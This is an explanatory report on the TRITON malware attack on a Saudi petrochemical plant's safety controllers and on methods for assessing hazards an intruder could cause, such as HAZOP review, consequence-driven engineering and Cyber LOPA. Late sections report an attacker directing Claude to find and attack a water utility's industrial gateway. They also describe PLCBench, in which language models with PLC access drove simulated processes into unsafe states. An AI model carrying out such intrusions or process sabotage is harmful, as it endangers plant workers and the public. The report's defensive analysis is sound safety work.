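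Gutmanis and Schneider gave conflicting accounts of what happened next. Gutmanis said that Schneider collected logs and diagnostics, checked the controller, studied the data in its laboratory and fixed what it took to be a mechanical problem. Schneider disputed this in a statement to Dark Reading for *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). It said that its staff had not been on site, and that the plant had removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. Disconnecting them from power had cleared their memory. Schneider's engineers found no fault in the parts and returned them.

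Schneider's point about the memory is plausible. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), a report by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, found that the malware's changes to the controller disappeared after a full reset. Sending the processors away for examination may therefore have destroyed the best evidence in them. It would not have removed the attackers' tools from the plant's other computers, but nobody looked there. The June investigation covered mechanics and engineering but not cybersecurity, according to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019).

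The plant restarted after about a week. A controller with no faulty parts had shut down a process that was running normally, which should have been a reason to keep investigating. The attackers had access to the network for another two months and, according to Gutmanis, ran their software several more times in June and July.

### The second trip and the investigation

The safety system tripped again at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August 2017. E&E News and Idaho National Laboratory agree on the date and time, but Dark Reading gives 7 August. The earlier date is more likely because the laboratory says the outage lasted ten days, and Saudi financial media reported the outage solved on 14 August. Engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or out in the plant.

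Early reports said that two safety controllers shut down, but Gutmanis later said there were six. E&E News reports that two emergency shutdown systems acted and that the attackers had compromised at least six controllers, which may explain the two figures.

The cost is also uncertain. Idaho National Laboratory describes a complete shutdown and puts the lost revenue at about $938,000. E&E News says the trip stopped only part of the complex, and that the company sold more than $9 billion of products a year. At that rate, ten days of sales would be about $250 million. Either most of the site kept running or the laboratory's figure covers only a small part of the loss.

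This time, the plant's engineers searched more widely. They found unexpected traffic from the office network to the workstations that run the plant, and called in a team from Saudi Aramco that included Gutmanis. At first, the team could not rule out that an employee was responsible. Then the team found attack tools on an engineering workstation. Gutmanis attributed this to the attackers becoming careless after going unnoticed for so long. The team also found unrelated malware that had been at the plant for years.

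The Aramco specialists couldn't remove the intruders, so Petro Rabigh hired FireEye. When the attackers realised that the plant had discovered them, they deleted traces of their tools and tried to keep their access while staff changed passwords. After the August trip, according to the FBI, they broke into a file server again to find out how the plant had responded.

FireEye published its first account on 14 December 2017 without naming the plant.

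### What the malware could do

The malware had two parts. The first ran on an ordinary computer and loaded the second into the safety controller's memory. The second let the attackers read and change the controller's memory and run their own instructions while the controller continued to operate.

The FBI describes this as complete remote control of the safety system. In the reactor example, an attacker with this control could raise the trip limit for the level from 85% to a value the vessel can never reach, or stop the logic solver from cutting the current to the shutoff valve. The attacker could also trip a healthy process.

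Dragos initially reported that the malware exploited no flaw in the controller. Schneider's later investigation showed that it had exploited one, which the company fixed in a version released in June 2018. The FBI warned in 2022 that some plants were still using older controllers.

The malware could install itself on a controller only when the controller's physical key switch was in the program position, according to ICS-CERT's official advisory, *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*. Dragos found that the plant had left the switch in that position during operation. Operators had received alarms that controllers were in program mode, but dismissed them because the plant's procedures required operators to acknowledge these alarms only once a day.

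CISA found that once the malware was installed, the controller carried out the attackers' commands whatever the position of the key switch. An engineer who noticed the alarm and turned the key back to run would have silenced the alarm and blocked a new infection, but left an existing one in place.

### Why the controllers tripped

The three processors in a Triconex controller check that they are running the same application code. On 4 August, this check failed and the controllers went to their safe state. The FBI attributes the failed check to bugs in the malware.

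Engineers use redundant processors mainly to handle random faults, such as a flipped bit in one module's memory. The check caught the malware because the attackers' mistake produced a similar mismatch. If they had made the same change correctly in all three processors, the extreme case of a shared failure, the modules would presumably have agreed with each other and carried out the wrong logic.

Relying on the attackers to make the same mistake again would be unwise. CISA describes a test in which a version of the malware with its known bugs fixed could run code of the analysts' choosing on a controller. An earlier edition of the analysis, ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan*, warned that the attackers might already have a working copy.

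The fail-safe design still deserves credit for shutting the process down when the processors could no longer agree, instead of continuing to run logic that might be wrong. The attackers' error therefore interrupted production, but a controller designed to keep the plant running might have left the malware in place and the operators unaware of it.

### Charges and sanctions

Iran was an early suspect because it had an obvious motive to attack Saudi industry, and FireEye's investigators found signs that a group linked to Iran had probed the plant's networks. But other clues pointed to Russia.

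In October 2018, FireEye publicly linked the intrusion to a Russian state research institute, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics (TsNIIKhM). Someone had used an internet address registered to the institute to read public reports about TRITON, and a nickname inside one of the attackers' tools also appeared on a Russian social media site. FireEye had "high confidence" in the link but acknowledged having no specific evidence that the institute had built TRITON itself.

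On 23 October 2020, the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2020) sanctioned the institute for undermining cybersecurity on behalf of the Russian government. A grand jury indicted one of its programmers, Evgeny Gladkikh, in June 2021, but the indictment did not become public until 24 March 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, he faces two counts related to damaging an energy facility and one of conspiracy to commit computer fraud.

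The indictment supports the basic timeline. Prosecutors allege that the hacking took place between May and September 2017 and that the malware caused two automatic emergency shutdowns. They also allege that the group researched similar US refineries between February and July 2018 and tried unsuccessfully to break into the computers of the company that owned them. The department notes that an indictment is only an allegation.

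### What the attackers wanted

If the attackers only wanted to stop production, they chose a difficult way to do it. The security company Tripwire noted in its summary of FireEye's findings that they had already reached the control system and could have shut the plant down from there. Attacking the safety controllers took specialised software and a great deal of preparation, and the trips led to the attackers' discovery. The control-system specialist Ralph Langner also told Dark Reading (2018) that there are easier ways to shut down a plant.

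In December 2017, Dragos nevertheless considered a shutdown the most likely outcome of an attack on a safety system. Tripping a plant takes relatively little knowledge of its process. To cause physical damage, an attacker has to know which safety function to remove, how to push the process past its limit, and whether a relief valve or another safeguard would still prevent the accident. This is a good argument that causing damage is difficult, but it is little evidence of what this group intended. A month later, Lee said that the attackers had been moving towards removing safety logic and had not meant to crash the system.

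Removing safety logic does no harm while the process stays within its limits. To cause an accident, an attacker must also push the process past those limits, and the attackers' access to the control system could have let them do so. CISA therefore considered it very likely that somebody had developed another component to attack the control system at the same time. US prosecutors allege that the malware was meant to make the safety system operate unsafely while appearing normal, which would let the attackers damage the refinery and injure people nearby.

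Yet nobody has publicly produced the second component. Schneider and other investigators found no payload for causing physical damage. Dragos never received some of the malware's files, so it could not determine what effect those files would have had on the plant. CISA noticed one file with functions that TRITON didn't use. It said these might have come from a related project against other industrial equipment, but that it had no hard evidence for this.

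A third possibility is that the attackers were exploring. Gutmanis thought the plant might have been a testing ground, and CISA considered the malware valuable for reconnaissance. Relations between Russia and Saudi Arabia were improving in 2017, which makes a decision to blow up a Saudi refinery hard to explain. The attackers' interest in the plant's response and the alleged research into US refineries a few months later would fit an experiment, but they would also fit preparation for a destructive attack.

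Given the evidence, a simple attempt to cause shutdowns is the least likely of these explanations. Choosing between preparation and exploration is much harder, and the attackers themselves may not have settled on one. Sources told E&E News that the group intended to keep its access and wait for the right moment. If so, it could have built a way to disable the plant's safety system before anyone had decided whether to use it.

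### Whether the safety system worked

Dragos argued that breaching a safety system's security does not necessarily make the plant unsafe, as long as the system still fails safe. In both known trips, the system failed safe by stopping the process, and there are no reports of injuries or physical damage.

However, both were false trips. No temperature, pressure or level had crossed a limit, so the safety functions never had to respond to a real demand. The trips showed that the controllers reacted properly to an internal fault, but not that a compromised controller would have cut off the fuel to a burner that had lost its flame.

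It is also unclear whether every safety function was available between June and August, when the attackers kept running their software. Dragos knew of no case in which the protection failed when the plant needed it, but the plant may not have needed it during that period. A proof test would not resolve the uncertainty either, because an attacker who can change the logic at will can leave it intact on the day of the test.

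The safety system was no longer independent of the control system, because the same intruders had access to both. They might have been able to drive the process towards an accident while preventing the safety system from shutting it down. Relief valves and other mechanical safeguards might have limited the harm, but a relief valve would not necessarily stop a furnace from exploding or toxic gas from escaping.

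The June trip also counts against the claim. The safety system's shutdown was a warning two months before the August outage, and investigators missed it. Gutmanis said the company "got lucky".

### The faults that investigators named

Gutmanis traced the intruders' route to the boundary between the office and plant networks. The firewall and demilitarised zone between them were secure in design, but staff had configured both poorly. Antivirus software had also flagged one of the attackers' tools.

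The next fault was that intruders could reach the safety controllers from computers they had already compromised. Dragos explains that many plants put their control and safety systems on one network because it saves wiring and lets operators see safety data on their normal displays. An intruder on that network can attack the safety controllers directly. A separate network for the safety system and its engineering workstation would remove that direct route but make routine changes less convenient.

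The older Triconex controllers also did not verify who was sending them a program. Newer models use digital certificates for this, which CISA considers an improvement but not a complete solution. If an intruder controls the engineering workstation that holds the certificate, the controller may accept the intruder's program.

Keeping the key switch in the run position was probably the cheapest precaution the plant missed. It would have stopped this malware from installing itself, without any new equipment or software. The once-a-day rule for acknowledging program-mode alarms made the mistake worse because it led operators to treat a potentially serious warning as routine.

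Some of the faults were organisational. Phil Neray of the security company CyberX blamed uncertainty about which team was responsible for making sure security measures worked. Engineers usually manage safety controllers and security staff handle intrusions, and the June trip was investigated only as an engineering problem.

It is hard to tell whether anyone has attacked another plant's safety system since then. FireEye reported in April 2019 that it had found the same group at a second critical infrastructure facility, but the group may not have reached that facility's safety system. In its 2022 notice, the FBI warned that the group was still targeting the energy sector, but it did not identify a second compromised safety controller. In later attacks, intruders interfered with protective relays at Polish renewable sites and with protection limits in an ordinary controller at the Israeli food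 plant, but neither case involved a confirmed breach of a separate safety system.

These accounts include no confirmed second case up to late 2026, but they do not rule one out. The first trip at Petro Rabigh looked like an equipment fault, and malware without the same bugs might not have caused a trip.

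## Finding the hazards an attacker can cause

Most hazardous plants have a list of the ways their process can go wrong, because engineers write one in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). An attacker who wants to cause physical harm has to work with the same chemicals and equipment, so this list is a good place to start looking for possible attacks. But it usually doesn't record which accidents somebody could cause on purpose.

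For a HAZOP, a team of operators, engineers and safety specialists divides the plant into sections that run under similar conditions. For each deviation that could occur in a section, such as high pressure, low temperature or reverse flow, the team writes down the possible causes, the consequences and the safeguards that would prevent the harm. If the safeguards look too weak, the team recommends better ones.

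### Two questions for each row

*Security process hazard analysis review* (Marszal, 2016) describes a method for searching a finished HAZOP for hazards an attacker could cause. Marszal runs Kenexis, a consultancy that promotes the method, so his claim that industry is rapidly adopting it deserves some caution. The method is simple enough to judge directly. Below, a "command" means anything an intruder can do by sending data, including changing a setpoint, replacing control logic or falsifying a reading.

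1. Take one row of the worksheet and ask whether a command could produce the cause. The answer is yes for a control loop that fails or a pump that stops, and no for a person who turns a hand valve.
2. Ask of each safeguard whether a command could disable it. Marszal answers yes for control loops, operators' responses to alarms, and safety functions on a programmable logic solver. He answers no for relief valves, check valves and mechanical overspeed trips.
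3. If any answer is no, move on to the next row.
4. If every answer is yes, an attacker could cause the accident. Add a safeguard that no command can disable, or set stricter security requirements for the equipment involved.

The table applies these steps to the stirred reactor from the first section. The overfill and loss-of-coolant hazards, and the assumptions about deaths, come from Tantawy and colleagues. The table adds a feed pump, check valve and hand valve for illustration. It also assumes that the relief valve is too small for a runaway reaction.

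| Cause | Consequence | Could a command produce the cause? | Safeguards a command could disable | Safeguards no command can disable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level loop holds the feed valve open | Overfill, two or more deaths | Yes | High-level alarm, high-level safety function | Dike, for spilled liquid only | New safeguard needed to protect people |
| Temperature loop closes the coolant valve | Runaway reaction, ten or more deaths | Yes | High-temperature alarm, high-temperature safety function | None | New safeguard needed |
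| Feed pump stops and the reactor's contents flow back | Unwanted reaction in the feed tank | Yes | Low-flow alarm | Check valve in the feed line | No new safeguard needed |
| Technician leaves a hand valve in the coolant line shut | Runaway reaction, ten or more deaths | No | High-temperature alarm, high-temperature safety function | None | Outside the review, left to the ordinary study |

The procedure needs some judgement, because a non-programmable safeguard should count only if it prevents the consequence in that row by itself. In the overfill, the dike only keeps the liquid from spreading, so the people next to the vessel would still be in danger. A team that applied the procedure literally would stop at the dike anyway, because no command can disable it.

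The loss of coolant is the clearest case for a new safeguard. Marszal analyzes a similar accident in a reactor cooled by a flow of hydrogen. If the hydrogen stops, the reaction runs away until the vessel and piping fail. The plant has two alarms and a safety function to prevent this, and he concludes that an attacker could disable all three.

He then considers two versions of the consequence. In the first, the accident would kill one person, and his example criteria require security level 2 on the four-level scale of the IEC 62443 standards. A security level is a set of requirements for designing and running part of a control network. Level 1 is meant to protect against casual exposure, and level 4 against a skilled, highly motivated attacker with extensive resources. Unlike a SIL, a security level doesn't specify a probability of failure. The team accepts level 2 because the plant can meet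 it with familiar measures.

If the accident would instead release a toxic cloud and kill several people off site, the criteria call for level 4. Few plants could reach that level without difficult and expensive changes. A relief valve would not stop the reaction, and a stronger vessel would not help because the temperature has no upper limit. Marszal's team therefore adds a second trip made entirely from analogue parts. For the reactor in the table, with ten or more possible deaths, a non-programmable safeguard is also the better choice. Stricter network security makes a break-in less likely but doesn't protect the vessel after one.

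The feed pump needs no new equipment, but the review shows that the check valve is the only safeguard in that row that an attacker cannot disable. Maintenance staff therefore need to know that a leaking check valve is a safety problem.

The hand valve row shows a weakness in the method. The team skips it because an intruder can't turn the valve, but an intruder could disable the high-temperature function and leave it disabled until a technician turns the valve by mistake. Attackers created a similar risk at the Polish renewable sites by disabling protective relays, though no electrical fault is known to have followed. In this reactor, a safeguard added for loss of coolant would also protect against the valve mistake if the safeguard responds to temperature. Elsewhere, the team should list every serious hazard whose only effective safeguards are programmable, whatever the cause.

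### Why the ordinary study misses attacks

HAZOP teams usually assume that one thing fails at a time. This is sensible for accidental failures, but an attacker who controls the PLC can make the level loop and the temperature loop fail in the same minute. Suppose each loop fails by accident once in ten years, independently, and each repair takes a day. Both loops would then be out of action together about 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × (1/365) = 0.000055 times a year, or once in 18,000 years.

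The assumption also affects the safeguards. According to Marszal, a HAZOP team checks whether the safeguards are adequate but typically doesn't consider that an attack could have disabled all of them. Even a relief valve, which takes no commands, may be too small. Engineers normally size it for the worst single cause, and two causes together could produce more flow than it can vent.

An attacker can also hide what is happening from the operator. A team that counts on the operator's response assumes the alarm will sound and the display will be right. In Marszal's example, the attacker disables the alarm and freezes the display at its last good value, much as Stuxnet played back old readings at Natanz. The worksheet lists the two alarms in that row as two safeguards, but both would fail for the same reason.

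Marszal's review corrects the assumption about safeguards, but it takes its causes from the existing HAZOP. A HAZOP can miss some deviations, though he writes that it covers virtually any deviation anyone can conceive of. In the Aurora test, closing a breaker at the wrong instant caused the damage, and a team working through deviations such as high flow and low temperature might never discuss that. The review also examines the HAZOP one row at a time, so it won't find an accident that requires the feed valve to be open and the coolant valve shut unless somebody has written a row for that combination.

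The team can fix this with little effort by adding one row for each controller. In that row, they assume that all the controller's outputs go to their most harmful positions together, at the worst moment, while the displays look normal. The safety system needs such a row too, because an attacker can use it to cause harm as well as disable its protection. For example, a false trip of the reactor's feed is safe, but if the same logic solver could also shut the coolant line, it would be another possible cause of a runaway reaction.

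### Starting from the worst event

Idaho National Laboratory, which ran the Aurora test, developed a broader method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. It assumes that a skilled and determined adversary who targets a network "can and will" get in. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) describes the method's four phases: the team chooses the events the organisation could least tolerate, maps the systems those events depend on, works out what an attacker would need to know and do, and looks for protections.

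The choice of events begins with a threshold for severity. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a transmission network outage that costs more than a million dollars to repair. The team lists events that would cross the threshold, including ones that human error or natural disasters have caused before, and drops any that a cyber attack could not cause. It scores each remaining event 0, 1, 3 or 5 on criteria such as area affected, duration, safety and cost.

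One of the criteria is how widely the organisation uses the targeted technology. A power company may install the same controller at every substation to simplify maintenance. Freeman and colleagues warn that if an attack disabled all of them, the company might not have enough people to repair or replace them. A HAZOP of one site would probably miss this risk. The French supermarket attack is a small-scale example, since the minor loss from one warm freezer becomes a national problem when repeated across hundreds of stores.

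In the last phase, the team first tries to make the physical damage impossible by changing the equipment or process. If that fails, it uses what it knows about the attacker's needs to detect preparations for an attack. Marszal's review also puts physical protection first, but involves much less work. Freeman and colleagues themselves call the Idaho method "a considerable undertaking".

### Starting from the network

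IEC 62443-3-2 starts from the control network. It covers defining the system, dividing it into zones and conduits, assessing the risk of each, setting target security levels and documenting the requirements (IEC, 2020). A zone is a group of devices with similar security needs, and a conduit is a connection between zones. The reactor's safety system, with its logic solver and engineering workstation, would normally be one zone, and any data link to the control system would be a conduit.

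*Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021), a guide from the industry group ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, describes the two stages of the assessment. In the initial stage, the team assumes that an attack succeeds and looks for the worst consequence, using the HAZOP if there is one. If the resulting risk is tolerable, the team can skip the second stage. According to the guide, this should happen only where the consequences are so minor that the plant wouldn't need a safety system.

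In the detailed stage, the team goes through each zone and conduit. It identifies threats and vulnerabilities, estimates the consequence and likelihood of an attack, and sets a target security level. It then recalculates the risk with existing countermeasures included and adds more until the risk is tolerable.

Estimating likelihood is the weak point. Patrick O'Brien, an engineer at the consultancy exida, contrasts a safety engineer's tolerable accident frequency of around one in 10,000 years with the hundreds of thousands of attempted intrusions that IT staff face every year. In the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment According to ISA/IEC 62443-3-2*, he reports that some specialists set the likelihood to 1 in the detailed stage too and rank hazards only by consequence, while others make cautious estimates from the skill and access an attack would require.

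Cusimano and Gale (2018), two consultants who carry out such assessments, are more optimistic. In *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*, they reject the argument that nobody can estimate the likelihood of a deliberate act. They point out that the people who protect the Olympic Games have to assess security risks too, and they recommend considering threats and vulnerabilities separately. But they acknowledge that no database of frequencies exists for cyber events and that the estimates mostly rank scenarios against each other. Such a ranking is enough to decide what to fix first, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a risk is low enough to leave alone.

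Inconsistent scales can also distort the scoring. In the 2021 guide's example tables, 1 marks the most likely attacks on the likelihood scale but the least likely ones in the risk matrix. A team that copied both tables would give near-certain attacks the lowest priority. O'Brien has seen plant staff receive a list of more than 300 possible ways into a system. He argues that such a list makes the analysis slower and worse because people who know the process can't follow it. He suggests starting from six broad categories, such as software and physical security.

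### Which method to use, and what IEC 61511 requires

The security review is the best first step for an existing plant with a good HAZOP, because it builds on work already done and identifies which vessel or machine needs another safeguard. The Idaho method suits organisations whose worst event would extend beyond one site, such as a grid operator or a large water utility. The zone-based assessment fits best when a company is designing or rebuilding a control network, because it produces drawings and requirements that suppliers can work to.

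They also work well together. The 2021 guide describes the Idaho method as useful input for a detailed assessment, and Marszal's review as more than an initial assessment but less than a detailed one, because neither method accounts for likelihood. McGlone, Marszal's co-author on the review, agrees that it isn't sufficient alone, and in *How to Quickly Determine if Safety Functions are Vulnerable to a Cybersecurity* tells plants to keep doing their normal cybersecurity assessments. Even a plant that dealt with every scenario in the HAZOP could lose weeks of production to an attack that damaged no equipment.

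The detailed assessment can include the search for accidents that an attacker could cause. In 2017, the International Society of Automation (ISA) published a procedure for safety systems called a cyber process hazard analysis, or cyber PHA. According to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, the team looks up the worst consequences in the hazard study and identifies scenarios in which an attacker could produce their causes and defeat every control barrier. Cusimano and Gale insist on a site visit beforehand. They consider questionnaires inadequate because a questionnaire can miss connections that exist in the plant but not on its drawings.

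IEC 61511, the process-industry safety standard, requires a security risk assessment of the safety system but does not prescribe one of these methods. The requirement is in clause 8.2.4 of the 2016 edition. Cusimano and Gale break it down into six parts:

- a description of the devices the assessment covers;
- the threats and the vulnerabilities they could exploit;
- the possible consequences and their likelihood;
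- the phases of the system's life, such as design, operation and maintenance;
- any further risk reduction the system needs;
- the measures that reduce or remove the threats.

The devices include the safety system and anything connected to it, which can include the control system, as exida's *How Secure Is Your Safety Instrumented System SIS* explains. The threats include intentional attacks. Clause 11.2.12 requires a design that can withstand the risks the assessment identifies. For guidance, the standard refers readers to three other documents totaling 479 pages.

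On this reading, neither Marszal's review nor the Idaho method would satisfy clause 8.2.4 on its own, because both leave out likelihood. A cyber PHA is meant to cover every part of the clause. However, a plant can comply with the clause and still overlook serious damage, because the clause is about the safety system and gives little help with machinery that doesn't have one. A flooded compressor, as in the Israeli refrigeration case, could fall outside the assessment.

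### How much the attacker knows about the process

The methods differ most in the attacker they assume. Marszal asks only what someone in control of the system could do. Freeman and colleagues assume that the attacker already has network and physical access, understands the process and has the necessary equipment and engineers. A detailed assessment under IEC 62443-3-2 can include weaker attackers, so a team can give lower priority to hazards that would take rare skills to cause.

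Some evidence suggests that these skills are rare. Drawing on Kaspersky's roundup for the second quarter of 2026, Help Net Security argues that attacks on machinery differ mainly in whether the attacker understood the equipment well enough to break it. Kaspersky's researchers called many recent attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Sending an instruction to a controller has been easy for years, but the attacker who destroyed the Israeli compressors also needed to know how refrigeration works.

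ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, is an example of the clumsy kind. The security company Darktrace found that an error in its check for the intended target made it delete itself before running its payload. Much of the code for communicating with controllers was unfinished. The malware could spread on USB drives, but the code meant to disrupt the water process only added text to a file.

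Darktrace nevertheless said that an activated version could have done real damage by raising chlorine levels and pressure, which is hard to reconcile with how little the code did. The self-deletion may have been a small mistake that the author could correct quickly, but writing the missing process code would take knowledge that the author may not have had. ZionSiphon is therefore good evidence that an attacker can want to sabotage a plant without knowing how, but it is little help in predicting what the next version would do.

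Destructive attacks are probably rare in large part because few attackers know enough to carry them out, but that is weak protection for a particular plant. Some damage takes very little knowledge. In Tureby, somebody turned a pressure setting to zero, and pipes burst the next day. An attacker can also learn about a plant from its own files. A completed HAZOP with a column for attacks is close to a set of instructions for wrecking the plant, so engineers should keep it off any network an intruder might reach.

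Dragos, the company that analysed the malware from Petro Rabigh, reported in 2026 that several groups were gathering this kind of information. According to TechTarget, the groups worked independently and for different geopolitical interests. They gained access to engineering workstations, copied configuration files and alarm data, and mapped control loops to learn how to disrupt the process. Dragos said this removed "the last practical barrier" between access and physical consequences.

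This is a strong claim from a company that sells protection against such groups. Copying a configuration file shows that an attacker is interested in the process, but not that they understand it. Attackers may also lack a motive to cause physical harm. Paddy Harrington of the research firm Forrester told TechTarget that organised criminals typically have little interest in doing so because it is bad for business. His argument doesn't apply to state-backed groups, although TechTarget suggests that fear of retaliation probably restrains them. Still, attackers could acquire the missing knowledge by spending months studying a plant from the inside, and Dragos's findings count against any assessment that assumes they will remain ignorant.

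AI could shorten that study. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. One target was the water utility in Monterrey. According to Help Net Security's account of Dragos's investigation, the attacker was looking for data to steal until a connection to industrial equipment turned up on the network. Claude identified the utility's industrial gateway as a valuable target. The attacker told Claude to attack the gateway, and it tried to guess passwords but failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway.

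The Monterrey case shows that a language model can direct an ordinary data thief towards industrial equipment, but not whether a model could work out how to harm a process. Claude recognised an important computer, but knowing which valve or pump to misuse is a different skill, and the attacker never got far enough to need it. Help Net Security therefore goes too far in concluding that a model able to recognise a gateway supplies what attackers have lacked.

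### Language models with access to a controller

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) tested this more directly by giving five language models access to four commercial PLCs. Each PLC controlled four simulated processes in turn: a tank, a heater, a heated mixing vessel and a group of four connected tanks. Each model made three attempts at every combination of PLC and process, for a total of 240 runs. The goal in each run was to push the process into an abnormal state and hold it there for 30 seconds.

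The models succeeded in 75 runs, or 31%. They failed in another 98 because they never read valid data from the controller. In five more, they read valid data but didn't change any value that affected the process. In the remaining 62, they changed a relevant value but didn't hold the process in the required state.

GPT 5.5 did much better than the other four models, succeeding in 38 of its 48 runs and at least once in all 16 combinations of controller and process. The others succeeded in 5 to 15 runs each. Nearly all the failures to read data occurred with two of the four controllers, which communicated in less accessible ways. Zhou and colleagues say this difficulty slows an attacker down, but warn against relying on it as a security boundary.

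More detailed process readings also helped the models, raising successes from 38 to 57 in a comparison of 90 matched runs on the controllers that were easier to read. The models could evidently learn a good deal by changing something and watching the response. This weakens the argument that scarce process knowledge limits attackers, at least for simple processes and attackers who can see accurate readings.

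However, the researchers gave each model a working network connection to the PLC, its address, a description of the process, the goal and live readings. The models didn't have to break into the network, but they did have to work out how to communicate with the controller and what its values meant. The controllers were also deliberately open to changes.

The result is even less informative about safety systems. Zhou and colleagues describe no independent safety system. The protective logic ran in the same PLC that the models were attacking, and the goals generally fell short of the limits that would trigger it, so a successful run often reached a bad state that the protection was not set to prevent. The experiment did not test whether a model could defeat a separate logic solver, let alone a relief valve.

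The study also had no operators, and the researchers did not measure equipment damage. Successful runs typically took dozens of actions. At a real plant, that much trial and error might trip the process or alert staff, if their displays were accurate. The study is good evidence that some models can use access to a controller to cause an unwanted physical state, but it doesn't show how often they would cause an accident at a plant with working protection layers.

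The mixing vessel result may be the most useful one for HAZOP teams. The vessel's protective logic responded to a high level by changing the flow in and out, but it did not adjust the heater. The models could therefore keep the level and temperature high at the same time despite this protection. A team that reviews one deviation at a time could easily miss the same combination.

Given this evidence, teams should assume a knowledgeable attacker for any hazard that could kill people. This adds little work to the review, because the two questions are the same whether the command comes from an attacker, a mistaken operator, or an AI agent with legitimate permission to write to the PLC. The expense comes later, when the plant has to buy a safeguard. For hazards that would only spoil a batch or stop production, teams can reasonably consider how much skill an attack would take and start with the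 hazards that are easiest to cause.

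## Calculating how much protection is needed when both systems can be attacked

When a review finds an accident that an attacker could cause, the plant has to decide how much more protection to add. For accidental failures, process engineers usually use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide this. They multiply the frequency of each cause by the probabilities that the protection layers fail, and compare the result with the accident frequency the company will tolerate. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, which they don't when one intruder can reach both the control system and the safety system.

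### The ordinary calculation

This example uses round numbers for an overfill of the stirred reactor. Causes such as a failed level loop or a wrongly set valve occur 0.1 times a year in total. A mechanical layer, such as a float-operated valve that shuts the feed line, fails one time in ten. The company tolerates 0.00005 overfills a year, or one in 20,000 years.

1. Without a safety function, the reactor overfills 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year, or once a century.
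2. The safety function may therefore fail in at most 0.00005 / 0.01 = 0.005 of the demands on it.
3. A PFD of 0.005 is a risk reduction factor of 200, which is in the SIL 2 band.

The overfill function from the first section would just meet this requirement. A layer may work against one cause but not another, so in a real LOPA engineers give each cause its own row and then add up the rows.

### One attack on both systems

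Now suppose that attackers get into the plant's control network once in 100 years, and that in one in ten of these attacks they can disable the control and safety systems together and open the feed. Only the float valve is then left to prevent an accident. Attacks would cause 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 accidents a year, twice the target.

That product doesn't include the PFD of the safety function, so better sensors, a third level transmitter or more frequent proof tests cannot reduce the product. The other nine in ten attacks matter much less because, if they reach only the control system, they add at most 0.009 demands a year to the existing 0.1, and the safety function responds to them like any other demand.

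The table compares three designs. The added layer in the last row is non-programmable and fails one time in 100.

| Design | Overfills a year from ordinary causes | From attacks on both systems | Total | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety function with PFD 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.00015 | 3 times |
| Safety function with PFD 0.0005 (SIL 3) | 0.000005 | 0.0001 | 0.000105 | 2.1 times |
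| PFD 0.005 plus the added layer | 0.0000005 | 0.000001 | 0.0000015 | 0.03 times |

On these figures, the reactor with the added layer would meet its target even if the safety function failed almost half the time. Relying on this would be unwise, because the two mechanical devices may not fail independently.

Engineers can already use fault tree analysis to account for shared causes of failure. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) recommends it in place of LOPA where dependence between layers is too large to disregard. A fault tree works backwards from the accident through the combinations of failures that produce it, so an attack on both systems can have its own branch. The table does the same by giving attacks a separate column.

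Even a fault tree for the overfill covers only one accident. Bassett (2025) points out in *Established Standards Help Secure the Functional Safety Lifecycle* that an attack can cause several at once. If an attack also caused a runaway reaction, the float valve would not protect against it.

### Cyber LOPA

Tantawy and colleagues generalized this calculation in a method called Cyber LOPA. The method distinguishes a direct attack on the safety system from a pivot attack, in which the intruder takes over the control system and then uses its data link to reach the safety system. A pivot attack may be the easier way into a well-protected safety system, because the safety system normally accepts the control system as a trusted source.

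Let b be the probability that a direct attack takes over the control system, and s the probability that one takes over the safety system. Let p be the probability of getting from the control system to the safety system, and r the probability of getting from the safety system to the control system. The probability that the attacker ends up with both is

b(s + p − sp) + (1 − b)sr.

The first term covers an attacker who compromises the control system directly and reaches the safety system either directly or through the control system. The second covers an attacker who fails to compromise the control system directly but reaches it through the safety system. In the case study, b is 0.033, s is 0.003, p is 0.0426 and r is 0.2813, so the formula gives 0.0023. Without a link between the systems, p and r would be zero and the result would be bs, or 0.0001, so the link makes a joint failure about 23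 times as likely.

The method then combines attacks with hardware failures. Let T be the tolerable accident frequency. Let A be the frequency of accidents that would remain if the safety function's hardware never failed, because an attacker had compromised the safety system. Let D be the frequency of further accidents if that hardware never worked. The total is A + D × PFD, and it must not exceed T. With its terms grouped in this way, the published limit is

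PFD ≤ (T − A) / D.

If A equals T, the hardware would have to be perfect, and if A is larger than T, no SIL is high enough. No SIL was high enough in the simple example because A was 0.0001 and T was 0.00005.

### The reactor case study

For the reactor at Qatar University, Tantawy and colleagues set a target of one overfill in a million years. Besides the safety function, the reactor's protection layers are the dike, the operator's response and, for some causes of overfill, a safety procedure. Without the safety function, ordinary LOPA gives 113 overfills in a million years, so the function needs a risk reduction factor of 113.

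Under Cyber LOPA, the figure rises to 117 even if nobody can compromise the safety system, because attacks on the control system create extra demands. Once attackers can reach the safety system, A becomes

148.7s + 7.6p(1 − s) overfills in a million years.

The probability of a direct attack, s, counts about twenty times as much as the probability of the last step of a pivot attack, p, because a pivot works only after the attacker has taken over the control system, which has a probability of 0.033. The design becomes impossible when s reaches about 0.0067 (1/148.7) with no pivot, or when p reaches about 0.132 with no direct attack.

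The researchers chose s = 0.003 and p = 0.0426 as a workable design point. Attacks then account for 77% of the tolerable accident frequency, which leaves 23% for hardware failures and raises the required risk reduction factor to 500. A function built to the ordinary requirement of 113 would allow about 1.8 times the tolerable number of accidents.

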